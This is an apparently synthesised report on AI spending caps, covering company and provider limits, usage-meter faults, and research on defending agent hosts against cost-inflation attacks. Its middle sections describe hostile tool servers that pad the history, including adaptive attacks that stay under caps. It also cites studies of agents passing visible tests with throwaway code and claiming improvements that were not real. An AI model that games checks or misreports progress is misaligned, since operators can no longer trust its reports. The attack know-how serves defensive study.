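Uber's policy is the best documented, because a spokesperson confirmed it. According to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026), each employee can spend $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, and spending on one tool does not reduce the allowance for another. Uber introduced the caps after using up its annual AI budget in four months. ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs* doesn't mention that the cap is per tool, so an engineer who uses two tools would appear to have $1,500 a month instead of $3,000. TechCrunch's *Uber caps employee AI spending after blowing through budget in four months* (2026) adds that employees can track their spending on a dashboard and sometimes get permission to exceed the cap.

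The figures for Apple come from unnamed people. In *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending*, Gurman reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that Apple had cut the daily limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 and planned to go as low as $100 for some teams. Many groups outside engineering already had a $100 limit, and Apple had considered $25 for some of them. Apple declined to comment. ITPro cites only the Bloomberg report and a TechCrunch article that repeated it for the limits, though it refers to "multiple reports".

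The Information first reported Tesla's limit of $200 a week. The Miami Herald says the limit followed bills of thousands of dollars a week for some employees. Test versions of products from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are exempt, and Electrek argues that Tesla is using the limit to push staff towards those products.

Advertising agencies described their policies in Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*. PMG allows $50 a day. It talks to employees who reach the limit more than once, and may give them a larger budget or advise them on using a different model. At Brainlabs, employees who use up their allowance show their work to their department head, who moves them to a higher one if the work is good.

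Domino Data Lab, a software company, gives each employee a monthly budget based on how much value it expects AI to add to that person's work. IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* reports that employees can approve their own increases. The budget would interrupt a runaway agent that couldn't approve an increase itself, but it wouldn't stop someone who had taken over the employee's account.

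The table converts the limits to a month with 21 working days:

| Company | Limit per person | Maximum per month | Route to an exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber | $1,500 a month per coding tool | $3,000 with two tools | Permission in some cases |
| Apple, some engineers | $200 a day | $4,200 | Senior leadership |
| Apple, many other groups | $100 a day | $2,100 | Senior leadership |
| Tesla | $200 a week | About $870 | xAI test products are exempt |
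| PMG | $50 a day | $1,050 | Review after repeated hits |
| Brainlabs | Allowance in tiers | No fixed maximum | Department head reviews the output |
| Domino Data Lab | Personal monthly budget | Varies | Employee approves it |

Apple's engineers can spend more in a month than Uber's, but a runaway agent at Apple can spend only $200 before the cap stops it. At Uber, a runaway agent could use up an engineer's $1,500 monthly limit for one tool in an afternoon, leaving the engineer without that tool for the rest of the month.

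Apple's daily limit is worse for long tasks than Uber's monthly cap. GPT-6 Astra cost nearly $400 per task on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, about twice Apple's daily limit, while Uber's cap would pay for three such tasks. Most work costs far less. Zhu and colleagues found that 99% of the developer sessions they recorded cost less than about $178, which would fit within Apple's daily limit but not PMG's.

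### Whether to cap staff

A spending cap sets the maximum loss from unexpected use in advance, whether the cause is a broken loop, a stolen account or an enthusiastic user. It may also do little to restrict work, since some Apple employees said few of their colleagues used the full $300.

Caps also make employees choose which tasks to use AI for. John Campbell of the agency Roast told Digiday that its limits had stopped some employees from using AI for repetitive tasks that ordinary software might do better. Domino's security chief, Chris Talevi, complained to IT Brew about employees who use the most powerful models to write emails. High spending is also weak evidence of good work. Bai and colleagues found that across reruns of the same task, accuracy stopped rising with cost.

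Opponents of caps can reply that an engineer's time costs much more than tokens. Willison (2026) calls Uber's policy rational and calculates that two tools at the cap would cost $36,000 a year, about 11% of the $330,000 median pay of Uber's software engineers in the United States. But at that pay, a working day costs about $1,270, so a cap that saves $1,500 in a month loses money if it makes an engineer lose two days' work. The time senior managers spend on exemptions adds to the cost.

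A cap can also discourage people from experimenting, especially those who don't yet know what AI can do for their work. Digiday presents this as a reason to experiment now, before providers raise prices to recover their investments. The case for experimenting now depends on prices rising, but Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told IT Brew that competition is driving them down. If prices keep falling, a company can pay less by postponing expensive experiments, though it will also find out later which ones were worth doing.

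How much a spending cap discourages employees from experimenting depends on its size. Apple's proposed cap of $25 a day would pay for about 25 average requests to a coding agent, by Zhu and colleagues' figures, so an employee could try many small tasks. It would not pay for a long unattended task, which is where agents differ most from older tools and can waste the most money.

Nobody in these reports measured what staff produced before and after a cap. Gurman says Apple's savings are unclear, and the agencies' evidence is executives' impressions. From what is known, a generous cap with quick exceptions seems much easier to defend than a low cap with slow ones, because it affects few people and still limits the damage from extreme spending.

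PMG and Brainlabs go further and use the limit to start a conversation about the work. Brainlabs's review comes closest to checking whether the money was well spent, but it takes a manager's time and happens after the employee has spent the allowance.

Some companies instead set rules for how staff use AI. Ramp bars its staff from using the most powerful models for certain recurring overnight tasks, such as a daily news briefing. Amazon told its engineers in October 2026 that not every task needs AI, according to ITPro. A rule like Ramp's doesn't restrict difficult one-off tasks, but it can't limit the cost of a mistake in permitted work.

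### Limits set by providers

Employers that pay for tokens set caps to protect themselves from high bills. On a flat subscription, the provider bears the cost of heavy use, so it also has a reason to set limits. Willison estimated that he used about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, and paid each company $100.

In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, which would take effect on 28 August alongside its existing five-hour limits. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic is putting a limit on a Claude AI feature* (2025), the company said that some people were running Claude Code around the clock and that one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth on a $200 plan. The limits were also meant to curb account sharing, and Anthropic expected them to affect less than 5% of subscribers.

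That figure was a forecast from the company imposing the limits, and it doesn't separate abuse from heavy legitimate use. An agent that runs all night may be serving ten people on a shared account or finishing one large project. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* reports complaints that Anthropic was punishing many users for the actions of a few. In the preceding weeks, many subscribers to the $200 plan had already lost access without explanation after a handful of requests, according to Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* (2025).

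Anthropic later raised weekly Claude Code limits by 50% for most paying subscribers from 13 May to 19 August (*Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (Saini, 2026) reported a permanent 25% increase from 14 September. If both percentages refer to the same standard limit, the current limit is about a sixth lower than during the promotion.

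### When the meter is wrong

A spending limit also depends on an accurate usage meter. On 1 November 2026, users of Grok Bot, an xAI agent also available through Cursor plans, reported that their weekly allowance had disappeared overnight. One went to bed with about half left and woke to find the meter at 100% used, with no tasks running, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Bot Users Say Limits Hit 100% Overnight*. Another said the meter kept moving between about 77% and 100%, and that their team had stopped work because it couldn't tell how much remained.

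Musk responded that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’* treats this as confirmation of a deliberate cut. But a Cursor employee, quoted by Under30CEO from another outlet's report, called the jump a fault and said that counters had stayed too high even after the company marked a related incident as resolved. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Grok Bot Costs Are Unsustainably High* cites Grok's official account for both causes, a reduced allowance and a separate display fault.

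The readings also suggest two causes. If a provider halves an allowance, a user whose meter read 50% will see it jump to 100% without doing anything. Several users reported that their readings roughly doubled, such as from 44% to 87% and from 35% to 78%. But a single cut can't explain a meter that swings back and forth, or one that fell from 100% on Sunday to 52% on Monday.

Cursor had the opposite fault in July 2026, when its usage meter stuck at 0%. In the forum thread *High Load, and usage percentage shows 0% and does not update*, one customer said an automated system had kept starting tasks because the meter showed plenty of allowance left. Cursor's staff first described the fault as a display problem, then acknowledged in the same thread that the limits themselves were not working properly. An enterprise customer reported losing hundreds of dollars an hour because team members' agents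 kept running past their spending limits.

Anthropic's usage reports also failed for about 28 hours in February 2026, according to its *Outage in usage reporting* (2026). Overcounting usage cuts operators off before they reach their limit, and undercounting lets them spend past it. Operators can detect either error by counting tokens themselves, but that won't restore access the provider has blocked.

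### What happens to unfinished work

A hard cap usually takes effect between calls. The gateway described in Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* checks a developer's spending at each request, refuses the request if they are over a cap, and reports when the limit resets. An agent stopped this way may have edited only half the files it needed to change. If the host has saved the history, resuming is cheap (about 40 cents for the forty-turn run in the first section). Otherwise the agent may have to start over.

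Work that reaches a daily spending cap can continue the next morning, but work that reaches a monthly cap on the tenth can be delayed for three weeks, and colleagues may change the same code in that time.

When a team on an older Cursor Teams plan reaches its shared spending limit, every member who depends on paid extra usage loses access. Cursor's staff confirmed in *Set each member's usage quota in the team version* that these plans have alerts for individual members but no enforced limits. Enterprise plans allow individual limits. If several apply to one person, Cursor uses the highest, whereas Anthropic's gateway by default uses the strictest of the person's group limits.

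Some limits let the work continue but change who pays for it or which model does it. In *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand*, a customer complained that the agent had continued past 100% and started incurring charges. Cursor's staff explained in *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool* that setting the paid limit to $0 prevents such charges but does not stop the agent from using up credits. They recommended pausing long-running agents as the meter approaches 100%. The enterprise customer affected by the July fault expected agents over their limit to switch to a separate allowance for Cursor's own model, Composer, which would keep a task going, possibly with worse results.

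Otherwise somebody has to raise the limit. Cursor's dialog at that point offers only increases, as its staff acknowledged in the thread *Billing*, so users have to go to the dashboard to turn paid usage off. Raising the limit can also cost more than expected. Cursor does not enforce limits instantly, so spending can run slightly over. On older plans it credits the customer for this overrun, but it may bill the amount after all if the customer raises the limit in the same month.

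Anthropic's *Extra usage for Team plans* describes a link that employees on Enterprise plans with a fixed number of seats can use to ask an administrator for more usage. If an agent reaches its limit overnight, the task may have to wait until the administrator is at work.

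## A fixed spending cap against a cap that rises with verified progress

An agent that reaches its spending limit overnight could keep working if the host raised the limit automatically. The host would need evidence that more money will produce results, most obviously that the agent has already completed part of the task. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues compared a fixed spending cap with one that rises when the host verifies such progress. They also measured the attack that these caps are meant to contain.

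### One tool result, many charges

The attack starts with an ordinary request. The agent calls a tool that the operator has already approved, and the tool returns a plausible result along with a reason to ask for more. The result then becomes part of the history, which the operator pays for again on every later call.

The tool results can be short enough to look normal in a size check on each one. In two of the six variants that Zhang and colleagues tested, each result had at most 1,000 tokens, less than half the length of an average web page. If every turn of a 20-turn run adds a 1,000-token result, the operator pays for 190,000 tokens of tool results, because the first result is included in 19 later calls, the second in 18, and so on.

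The researchers could put a price on 69 attack runs and nine honest ones:

| Kind of run | Priced runs | Median cost | Highest cost | Runs above $0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 | 0 |
| All attacks | 69 | $0.715 | $3.404 | 51 |
| Attack with steady results | 16 | $1.293 | $3.404 | 14 |
| Attack that starts small, then grows | 19 | $0.582 | $0.715 | 17 |
| Attack that adapts to limits | 14 | $0.083 | $1.368 | 5 |

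These figures use list prices and ignore cache discounts. In separate runs, those discounts halved the cost on Mistral's service but cut it by less than 1% on Groq's.

The gap between $0.025 and $3.40 mostly reflects the number of turns, so it is harder to police than it looks. When Zhang and colleagues compared honest and hostile runs of the same length, four turns with four tool calls, the attacks cost 0.88 to 1.31 times as much as the honest runs. Longer honest tasks in the same paper cost about $0.11 each, more than four times as much as the most expensive of the nine.

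### Attacks that stay below the cap

In the adaptive attack, the hostile tool starts with small results and enlarges them only while the agent keeps calling it. Nine of the 14 priced runs of this attack cost $0.10 or less, which shows that a cautious attack can do damage without exceeding a $0.10 cap. The host wasn't enforcing such a cap in these runs, so they don't show an attacker discovering the cap and stopping just short of it.

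Any fixed cap above the cost of an honest run lets an attacker spend the difference. With a median honest cost of 1.4 cents and a cap of 10 cents, an attacker can add 8.6 cents to each run, about six times the honest cost. Over 10,000 runs, that adds up to $860 to an honest bill of $140. The attacker can estimate the cap from runs that end early. A cap of 3 cents would reduce the difference to 1.6 cents per run, but it would also stop every honest task that costs 11 cents.

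### Four controls and what they cost honest work

Before sending a tool result back to the model, Zhang and colleagues' host checks the size of the prompt, its growth since the last call, the number of tool calls and the money spent. They tried three settings, of which this is the middle one:

| Control | Limit | Honest runs stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt size | 20,000 input tokens in a call, 50,000 in a run | 0 of 1,050 short runs (20,000-token limit alone) |
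| Growth per turn | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first call's input | 2 of 1,050 short runs |
| Tool calls | 5 consecutive turns, 3 calls in a turn, 15 in a run | 60 of 60 long workflows |
| Money | $0.10 in a run | 7 of 60 long workflows |

The low numbers for prompt size and growth come from runs that averaged about three turns. The harmless forty-turn run in the first section would exceed 20,000 input tokens on turn 9. A prompt-size limit also reacts slowly. Across six recorded attacks, it triggered at turn 4.7 on average, after about a quarter of the attack's cost, while a slightly adjusted growth monitor triggered at turn 2.3, after about a twentieth.

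Both false alarms from the growth monitor came from runs with a very short first prompt, and a normal tool result can easily be more than three times as long as such a prompt. Treating every first prompt as at least 768 tokens long removed both false alarms, but the researchers chose that correction after seeing the errors.

The limit on consecutive tool turns did the most harm. The 60 workflows needed 8 to 12 steps, and the host stopped all of them at turn 6. Zhang and colleagues then changed the limit to apply only when the history is also growing abnormally, and the new rule stopped none of the 60. They had designed it on these same workflows, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do on others.

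The new rule may also let slow attacks through, such as Yu and colleagues' repeated status checks, which might never trigger the turn limit. The turn limit that caught slow-growing attacks in tests was the original version, which also stops every long workflow.

All three settings stopped all 41 recorded multi-turn attacks. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so the researchers also constructed sequences to evade the growth monitor. The other controls stopped these, but only after some had cost as much as 10.5 cents. One recorded attack that moved between several tools cost 12.8 cents before a control acted. Together, the four controls keep the loss from one run near the cap, but a patient attacker can still cause that much loss in every run.

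Few tool developers have anything similar. Zhang and colleagues scanned the code of 3,830 public tool-server projects and found at least one of the four kinds of safeguard visible in 71, and all four in none. The host has to limit a hostile server anyway, because an operator can't rely on that server to limit itself, so the lack of server safeguards matters less than it seems to.

### The experiment with 24 workflows

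With the turn limit relaxed, the $0.10 cap was the only control still stopping honest workflows. Zhang and colleagues tested a rising cap on 24 new workflows in six categories, all with the model Mistral Small 4. Each workflow had ten milestones in a fixed order, and the host had the correct answers, so it could check each milestone itself. The cap rose like this:

1. The run starts with $0.10.
2. After seven verified milestones, the cap rises to $0.13.
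3. After all ten, it rises to $0.16, which leaves the agent money to write its final answer.

Neither the agent nor a tool could raise the cap by claiming progress. Each workflow ran once under the rising cap and once under a fixed cap of $0.10, in alternating order. A run counted as successful only if it reached all ten milestones and its final answer matched the expected one exactly.

| | Fixed cap | Rising cap |
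| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful runs | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Stopped by the cap before completion | 9 | 0 |
| Tool failures | 2 | 2 |
| Mean cost per run | $0.099 | $0.113 |
| Total cost per successful run | $0.183 | $0.123 |

The rising cap cost 14% more per run but a third less per success, because nine runs under the fixed cap incurred costs but were stopped before they finished. Of the 21 workflows with a usable result under both caps, nine had different outcomes, and the rising cap did better in all nine. If the two caps were equally good, a split that uneven would occur in about one in 256 experiments.

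### How much a higher ceiling explains

The difference is real, but the experiment doesn't show that checking progress caused it, because the rising cap let runs spend up to $0.16 and no group of runs had a fixed cap of $0.16.

The published results allow a good guess at how that group would have done. A fixed cap of $0.16 is never lower than the rising cap, which stopped none of its 24 runs. Unless the agent behaves differently when the cap changes, the fixed cap would have stopped none of them either, and the same 22 would have succeeded. So on honest work, a cap that rises with verified progress can at best match a fixed cap set at its maximum.

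The check can save money only on runs that make no progress, because they stop at $0.10 instead of $0.16. If one run in a thousand is hostile and makes no progress, the check saves at most 60 cents over 10,000 runs. With caps of $10 and $16, it would save at most $60. Honest runs that stall are much more common than attacks, so they would probably account for most of the savings. The experiment included no attacks, so it didn't measure how much the check saves on them.

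Other evidence also suggests that a larger budget alone raises success. In a controlled experiment, *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gave a small open model short faulty programs to repair. With enough tokens for one, two or four attempts, the model repaired 63.0%, 70.8% and 82.4% of them, with no progress check at any level. On a larger set of tasks, a two-attempt cap lowered success from 73.5% to 53.5% but cut the tokens used per repaired program about twelvefold. A low cap can therefore save money if someone can redo the failed repairs cheaply.

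*More with Less* (Gao and Peng, 2025) came closest to isolating the effect of a staged limit. On 100 coding tasks, the host gave agents an initial turn limit and extended it once if they ran out, without checking for progress. Costs were 6% to 24% lower than with a fixed limit at the same final ceiling, and success rates differed by no more than three percentage points.

Gao and Peng attribute the saving to a high fixed limit wasting turns on easy tasks, but unused turns cost nothing. A likelier explanation is that the host told the agent after every step how many turns it had left, and a smaller number made it finish sooner. Nabi and colleagues found no such benefit from telling an agent its token budget. The agent solved 57.9% of tasks when told its budget and 60.7% when the prompt contained an unrelated sentence instead. An agent may find turns easier to plan around because it can count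 them, though the two studies also used very different models.

Several details of the 24-workflow experiment make its exact numbers hard to transfer:

- The tasks cost close to the cap. The researchers used measurements from earlier trials to decide how much data each task contained, and runs under the rising cap cost 11 cents on average. A cap set just below the normal cost will stop many runs, whereas a cap at $0.05 might have stopped nearly all of them and one at $0.20 none.
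- Caching affected who won. The fixed cap succeeded in 4 of 12 workflows when it went first and 9 of 12 when it went second, with earlier text already in the provider's cache. The rising cap succeeded in 11 of 12 either way.
- The other three controls were off. At Mistral's price, the 50,000 input tokens that the middle setting allows cost less than a cent, so the prompt-size limit would probably have stopped these workflows long before they spent ten.

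Zhang and colleagues also ran a smaller check with another model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 12 workflows. Nine succeeded under the rising cap and none were cut off. When they replayed the same runs under a fixed $0.10 cap, seven succeeded and two were cut off. The rising cap again did better, but by a much smaller margin than in the larger test.

### What a host can count as progress

The host in the experiment had the answers in advance. An operator who had them wouldn't need the agent, so a real host has to check progress against something else.

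*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) recommends dividing a long task into stages by acceptance conditions, such as passing the integration tests or finding the bug, rather than by a number of turns or tool calls. A benchmark's designer knows where the bug is, but a host generally can't confirm that an agent has found it until a repair works.

In debugging, a host could release money when the agent produces a test that reproduces the fault, and again when that test passes on the repaired code and no other test has broken. Reproducing the hardest bugs may take most of the budget. An agent that has ruled out six explanations has made progress that a host cannot verify, so a cap that rises only at milestones would stop it at the same point as an agent that keeps repeating itself. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), which describes a cost controller for coding agents, acknowledges that the controller can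 mistake a difficult but productive task for a failure loop. The controller therefore redirects an agent before stopping it, and leaves uncertain cases alone.

Tests that the agent writes or chooses are weak evidence of progress. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 coding runs and checked the work at intermediate points with tests hidden from the agent. The hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs in which the agent's own tests had passed. *FeatureArc* (2026) studied agents that extended software in stages, and found that only 52.7% of the stages that passed the agent's own tests also passed hidden tests. For stages that came after a failed stage, the figure was 24.5%. A host that accepted these passes as milestones would often give the agent more budget to build on broken code.

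Better tests don't fully solve the problem if the agent can see them. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents with access to the acceptance tests passed them with a throwaway demonstration program, while the software library the user requested was missing or unused. If the host had used those tests as milestones, it would have verified each one correctly and still released money for the wrong work.

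Research and other open-ended work often has no test. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly try to improve a product and measured the effect on simulated users whom the agent couldn't reach. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of them brought no gain or made things worse. A second model judged the rounds by reading the full text of the product and the changes. It did little better, and 44% of the rounds it accepted had made things worse. The second model made no such mistakes on a task where the product itself showed whether the work had succeeded. The pilot was small, but it suggests that a host shouldn't release money on the basis that a model read the record and found it convincing.

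For a research task, a host can check that a cited document exists and contains the quoted passage, but it can't as easily check that the document helps answer the question. A hostile search tool could therefore supply genuine but useless documents indefinitely. An operator could instead ask a person to approve the next release of budget, but this would turn the rising cap into a soft limit and bring overnight delays.

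Verified progress also doesn't prove that the rest of the spending was necessary. Zhou and colleagues' hostile server eventually returned the correct result, and the agents that did unauthorized work in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' study still finished their own tasks. An agent under either attack could pass every milestone and receive the higher cap, which would limit the loss to $0.16 instead of $0.10.

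A milestone near the end of the task may release money when the agent should stop. Yang and colleagues found that the share of a run's cost that one model, Qwen3.6-27B, spent after its tests first passed was 42% in one agent program and 66% in another. In the first program, the model submitted the code it already had in at least 80% of these runs. Stopping that program once the same code had passed twice saved 23% of the cost and lowered the success rate by about one percentage point, although the study couldn't rule out a drop of more than two points. After the last milestone, a host could reasonably release only enough money for the agent to submit its work.

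### Compressing old results or deleting them

A host can also reduce the cost of each turn by keeping less of what the tools return. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of handling old results: keeping them in full, replacing each with a note that it had been there, and compressing each into a short list of facts with a program that makes no model calls.

In the 12 tasks mentioned in the first section, the final answer required a record from every step. Deleting history therefore left only 2 successes with each provider. Compressing it led to 10 successes with one provider and 11 with the other, about as many as keeping the full history. In a second version of the tasks, each new result repeated the earlier facts, and deletion did little or no harm. Keeping the full history cost 21% to 39% more than the alternatives, but each run cost only about 0.05 cents, so these percentages may not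 hold for long runs.

Coding agents tolerate deletion of their history much better. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, deleted parts of the history in 9,400 runs on real software repairs. Success did not fall significantly in 37 of 42 comparisons when the host left the latest two turns intact. It fell in 19 of 42 when the host deleted text before the agent could read it. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, found that hiding older tool results halved the cost of coding runs, and that agents solved as many tasks this way as they did with summaries written by a model.

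A likely reason for the difference is that a coding agent can reopen a file. The agents in the deletion study reread files at up to 7.5 times the usual rate. In Zhang and colleagues' tasks, however, one missing record was enough to spoil the answer.

However, deletion may not save money. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues included cache discounts and found no savings in any of their 42 comparisons with delayed deletion, and costs were significantly higher in 26. According to *Context Has a Price* (2026), when a host edits old text, the operator loses the cache discount on everything after the edit and pays the full rate for it on the next call.

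Suppose a tool returns 20,000 tokens on turn 5 of a forty-turn run with Claude Opus 5.5. With caching, rereading that result costs 14 cents over the rest of the run. Deleting it after turn 20 saves 8 cents of rereading, but the host then pays 15 cents to cache the 30,000 later tokens again. Shortening it after the agent has read it once saves almost the whole 14 cents, because there are few later tokens to cache again.

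Extra turns can then cancel the saving. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) found that in 600 recorded coding runs, the number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in cost, and the average size of a tool result accounted for 4%. Some of this is arithmetic, since a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its turns, but it still means that a host shouldn't save tokens in a way that makes the agent fetch the same information again.

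Kumar and Pandey recommend that a host mark where it has removed something and provide a way to get it back. When a tool cut its output short and explained how to narrow the request, agents narrowed it on their next step 77% of the time, compared with 44% when they saw only that text was missing. Calling a hostile tool again gives the attacker another turn. A host can avoid this by storing the original result and returning only the part the agent asks for.

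## Budgets calibrated on past runs, with a reserve for interrupted tasks

Even a cap that rises with progress needs a starting amount, which an operator can calculate from records of honest runs. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, do this for the individual steps of a task. They also hold back some tokens so that a step that uses up its budget can resume.

### One grant per step

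Before a run starts, the host splits the task into steps using the operator's plan for that type of task. An airline might split a cancellation into finding the booking, checking the fare rules and issuing the refund. The agent decides how to carry out each step but can't add steps, because every new step would bring a new budget.

When a step begins, the host gives it a single grant of tokens. Retrying, replanning or restarting the step under another name does not renew the grant. Every model call goes through a gateway, which reserves the maximum number of tokens the call could use before it runs, as in Khan's tests. The gateway also interrupts a step when it detects identical calls, repeated errors or a series of calls that changes nothing.

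A step counts as complete only when the host has confirmed its result in the operator's own records, such as a refund in the database. The next step then starts with a short list of facts instead of the old conversation, so text that an attacker planted in one step mostly stops adding to the bill when that step ends.

### Calculating the grant

Chen and colleagues first work out how large a grant each step in a past run would have needed. This is more than the step used, because each reservation has to allow for the longest possible reply. Suppose a step made two calls, with 5,000 and 7,000 input tokens, and each reply took 500 tokens. The first call used 5,500 tokens. If replies may take up to 16,000 tokens, the second call then had to reserve 23,000 more. The step therefore needed a grant of at least 28,500 tokens to finish, although it used only 13,000.

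The calculation then takes the most demanding step of each past task and proceeds like this:

1. Take a high quantile of these figures as the baseline. The paper uses the 95th percentile.
2. Divide the past tasks into five groups. For each group, recalculate the baseline from the other four and record how far each task lies above or below it. This difference is the task's score.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and choose the one ranked ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where α is the share of tasks that may exceed the budget and the brackets mean rounding up.
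4. Add the chosen score to a baseline calculated from all the tasks, then add 2%.

If the step's first call could cost more than the figure from step 4 allows, the host bases the grant on that call instead.

The rank in the third step comes from a symmetry argument. If a new task resembles the past ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the n+1 positions among theirs. The chance that it is no higher than the kth-lowest past score is then at least k/(n+1), which reaches 1−α when k is (n+1)(1−α). This rank exceeds n, so no such score exists, if there are fewer than 9 past tasks for α = 0.1, 19 for α = 0.05 or 99 for α = 0.01.

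Budgets based on the minimum number of tasks can be very loose. Suppose the most demanding steps of nine past tasks needed 20, 22, 25, 26, 28, 30, 33, 38 and 60 thousand tokens. The operator sets α to 0.1, uses the 90th percentile and leaves out one task at a time. With so few tasks, the 90th percentile is the largest figure. Leaving out the 60,000-token task gives a baseline of 38,000, so that task's score is 22,000, the highest of the nine and the one the rule selects. Adding this score to the 60,000 baseline from all nine tasks gives a grant of 82,000 tokens before the extra 2%. That is almost three times the median of 28,000, mostly because of one unusual task.

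Chen and colleagues use one calibrated figure for all steps in a domain, such as airline or retail service. A simple lookup therefore gets about as large a budget as the hardest step, and an attacker can use the excess. A cap on the whole run limits the total. Separate figures for each kind of step would be tighter but would require enough past examples of each.

### How reliable the calibration is

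Chen and colleagues set α to 0.05 but say their method does not formally guarantee that 95% of tasks will stay within budget. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why such methods lack a guarantee. The guarantee holds if an operator calculates the baseline from one set of tasks and the scores from another, then keeps that baseline. Chen and colleagues instead recalculate the baseline from all the tasks after scoring, so the scores measure the errors of baselines slightly different from the final one.

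This kind of shortcut can fail every time in contrived cases, but Barber and colleagues found that it usually comes close to its target when the prediction is stable, meaning that leaving out a few examples barely changes it. A percentile of 200 tasks is plausibly that stable, and a percentile of 20 less so. An operator with plenty of records can reserve some of them for computing the scores and get the guarantee, as long as future tasks resemble past ones.

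Failed tasks are a more practical problem. Chen and colleagues give a past task that never finished an infinite score, because nobody knows what finishing it would have cost. With their 23 airline tasks, the rule selects the highest score, so a single failure would leave no usable budget. Two failures would have the same effect with their 58 banking tasks. Yet an agent without these budgets failed 55% of banking tasks in their tests, so either far fewer calibration runs must have failed, or the researchers repeated or excluded failures. The paper also reports results for a small trial domain that had only three past tasks, though the minimum is 19.

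*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) explains that counting every run a host stops early as over the limit makes predictions too high, while ignoring those runs makes predictions too low. The paper proposes continuing a random sample of the stopped runs in an isolated environment and giving those results extra weight. If the host continues one in four, for example, each overrun it finds counts as four.

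### Resuming an interrupted step

Even with perfect calibration, an α of 0.05 means up to one legitimate task in twenty will need more than its grant. The host therefore keeps 10% of the run's total token cap as a recovery reserve. All steps share the reserve, nothing refills it, and a run can draw on it at most three times. Without these limits, an attacker could keep interrupting a step to get more tokens.

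Before resuming, the host settles outstanding charges and checks whether the interrupted action took effect. A payment may have gone through even though the tool reported a timeout, so the host never repeats an action if it can't tell whether the first attempt worked. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes repeating a read, which may be fine, from repeating a call that could duplicate an operation. It also recommends resuming from the last approved state rather than the newest one, which may include work that failed a check.

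Chen and colleagues' host restarts the step with a new history built from confirmed facts, leaving out any results it has withheld as suspect. The agent no longer rereads an attacker's text, so it may need far fewer tokens to finish than the interrupted attempt used.

### Tests without an attack

Chen and colleagues used the benchmark from *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), in which an agent serves a simulated customer and a program can check the outcome. In some telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, and the agent has to guide the customer in using them. The 127 test tasks came from five domains.

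The comparison agent received the same plan of steps but had no calibrated grants, gateway or reserve. The averages without an attack were:

| Model | Success, plan only | Success, full system | Tokens, plan only | Tokens, full system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 76% | 76% | 179,400 | 179,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83% | 86% | 139,300 | 137,400 |

The improvement on DeepSeek is about four tasks, which could easily be chance, and the paper gives no error ranges. Telecom tasks used 9.1% more tokens on Qwen and 4.6% more on DeepSeek, but other domains offset this. The budgets therefore did little harm to legitimate tasks overall. Both agents had the plan, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of splitting tasks into fixed steps.

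### Tests under attack

The researchers tested three attacks separately, each at four levels of intensity. One returned a single oversized tool result, another added text that stayed in the history, and the third made tools report false errors. At the highest intensity, Qwen's averages were:

| Attack | Tokens, plan only | Tokens, full system | Reduction | Share of the attack's extra tokens avoided |
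| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | 96% |
| Text that stays in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 65% |
| Repeated errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 29% |

The last column measures extra tokens relative to the 179,400 that the comparison agent used without an attack. The saving under repeated errors is small partly because that attack increased token use by only 22%. On DeepSeek, the full system cut token use by about 74% under the oversized results, close to the Qwen figure.

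Simpler controls might have worked as well against oversized results. A host can shorten or refuse any result above a set length, and a plain run cap would also have limited the loss. Chen and colleagues didn't compare their system with either control, so their results don't show how much the calibration contributed.

Lower token use can also mean that the agent finished less work. Under the heaviest version of the history attack, the full system completed 43% of tasks on Qwen, compared with 57% for the plan-only agent. The full system used fewer tokens on average, but dividing that average by the success rate gives about 495,000 tokens per successful task, compared with 482,000 for the plan-only agent.

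The same calculation is more favorable to the system under repeated errors. At the highest intensity, the system completed 48% of tasks, against 43% for the plan-only agent, so it used about 432,000 tokens per successful task instead of 508,000. That is 15% fewer, although the result depends on a difference of about six tasks.

### How much depends on the reserve

Chen and colleagues also ran the system without its reserve, so that an interrupted step stayed interrupted. The table gives Qwen's success rates over all four intensities. The paper has no such average for the plan-only agent, so the first column is an estimate from the differences it reports at each intensity:

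| Attack | Plan only (estimate) | Grants without reserve | Grants with reserve | Share of reserve used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text that stays in the history | about 60% | 21% | 58% | 39% |
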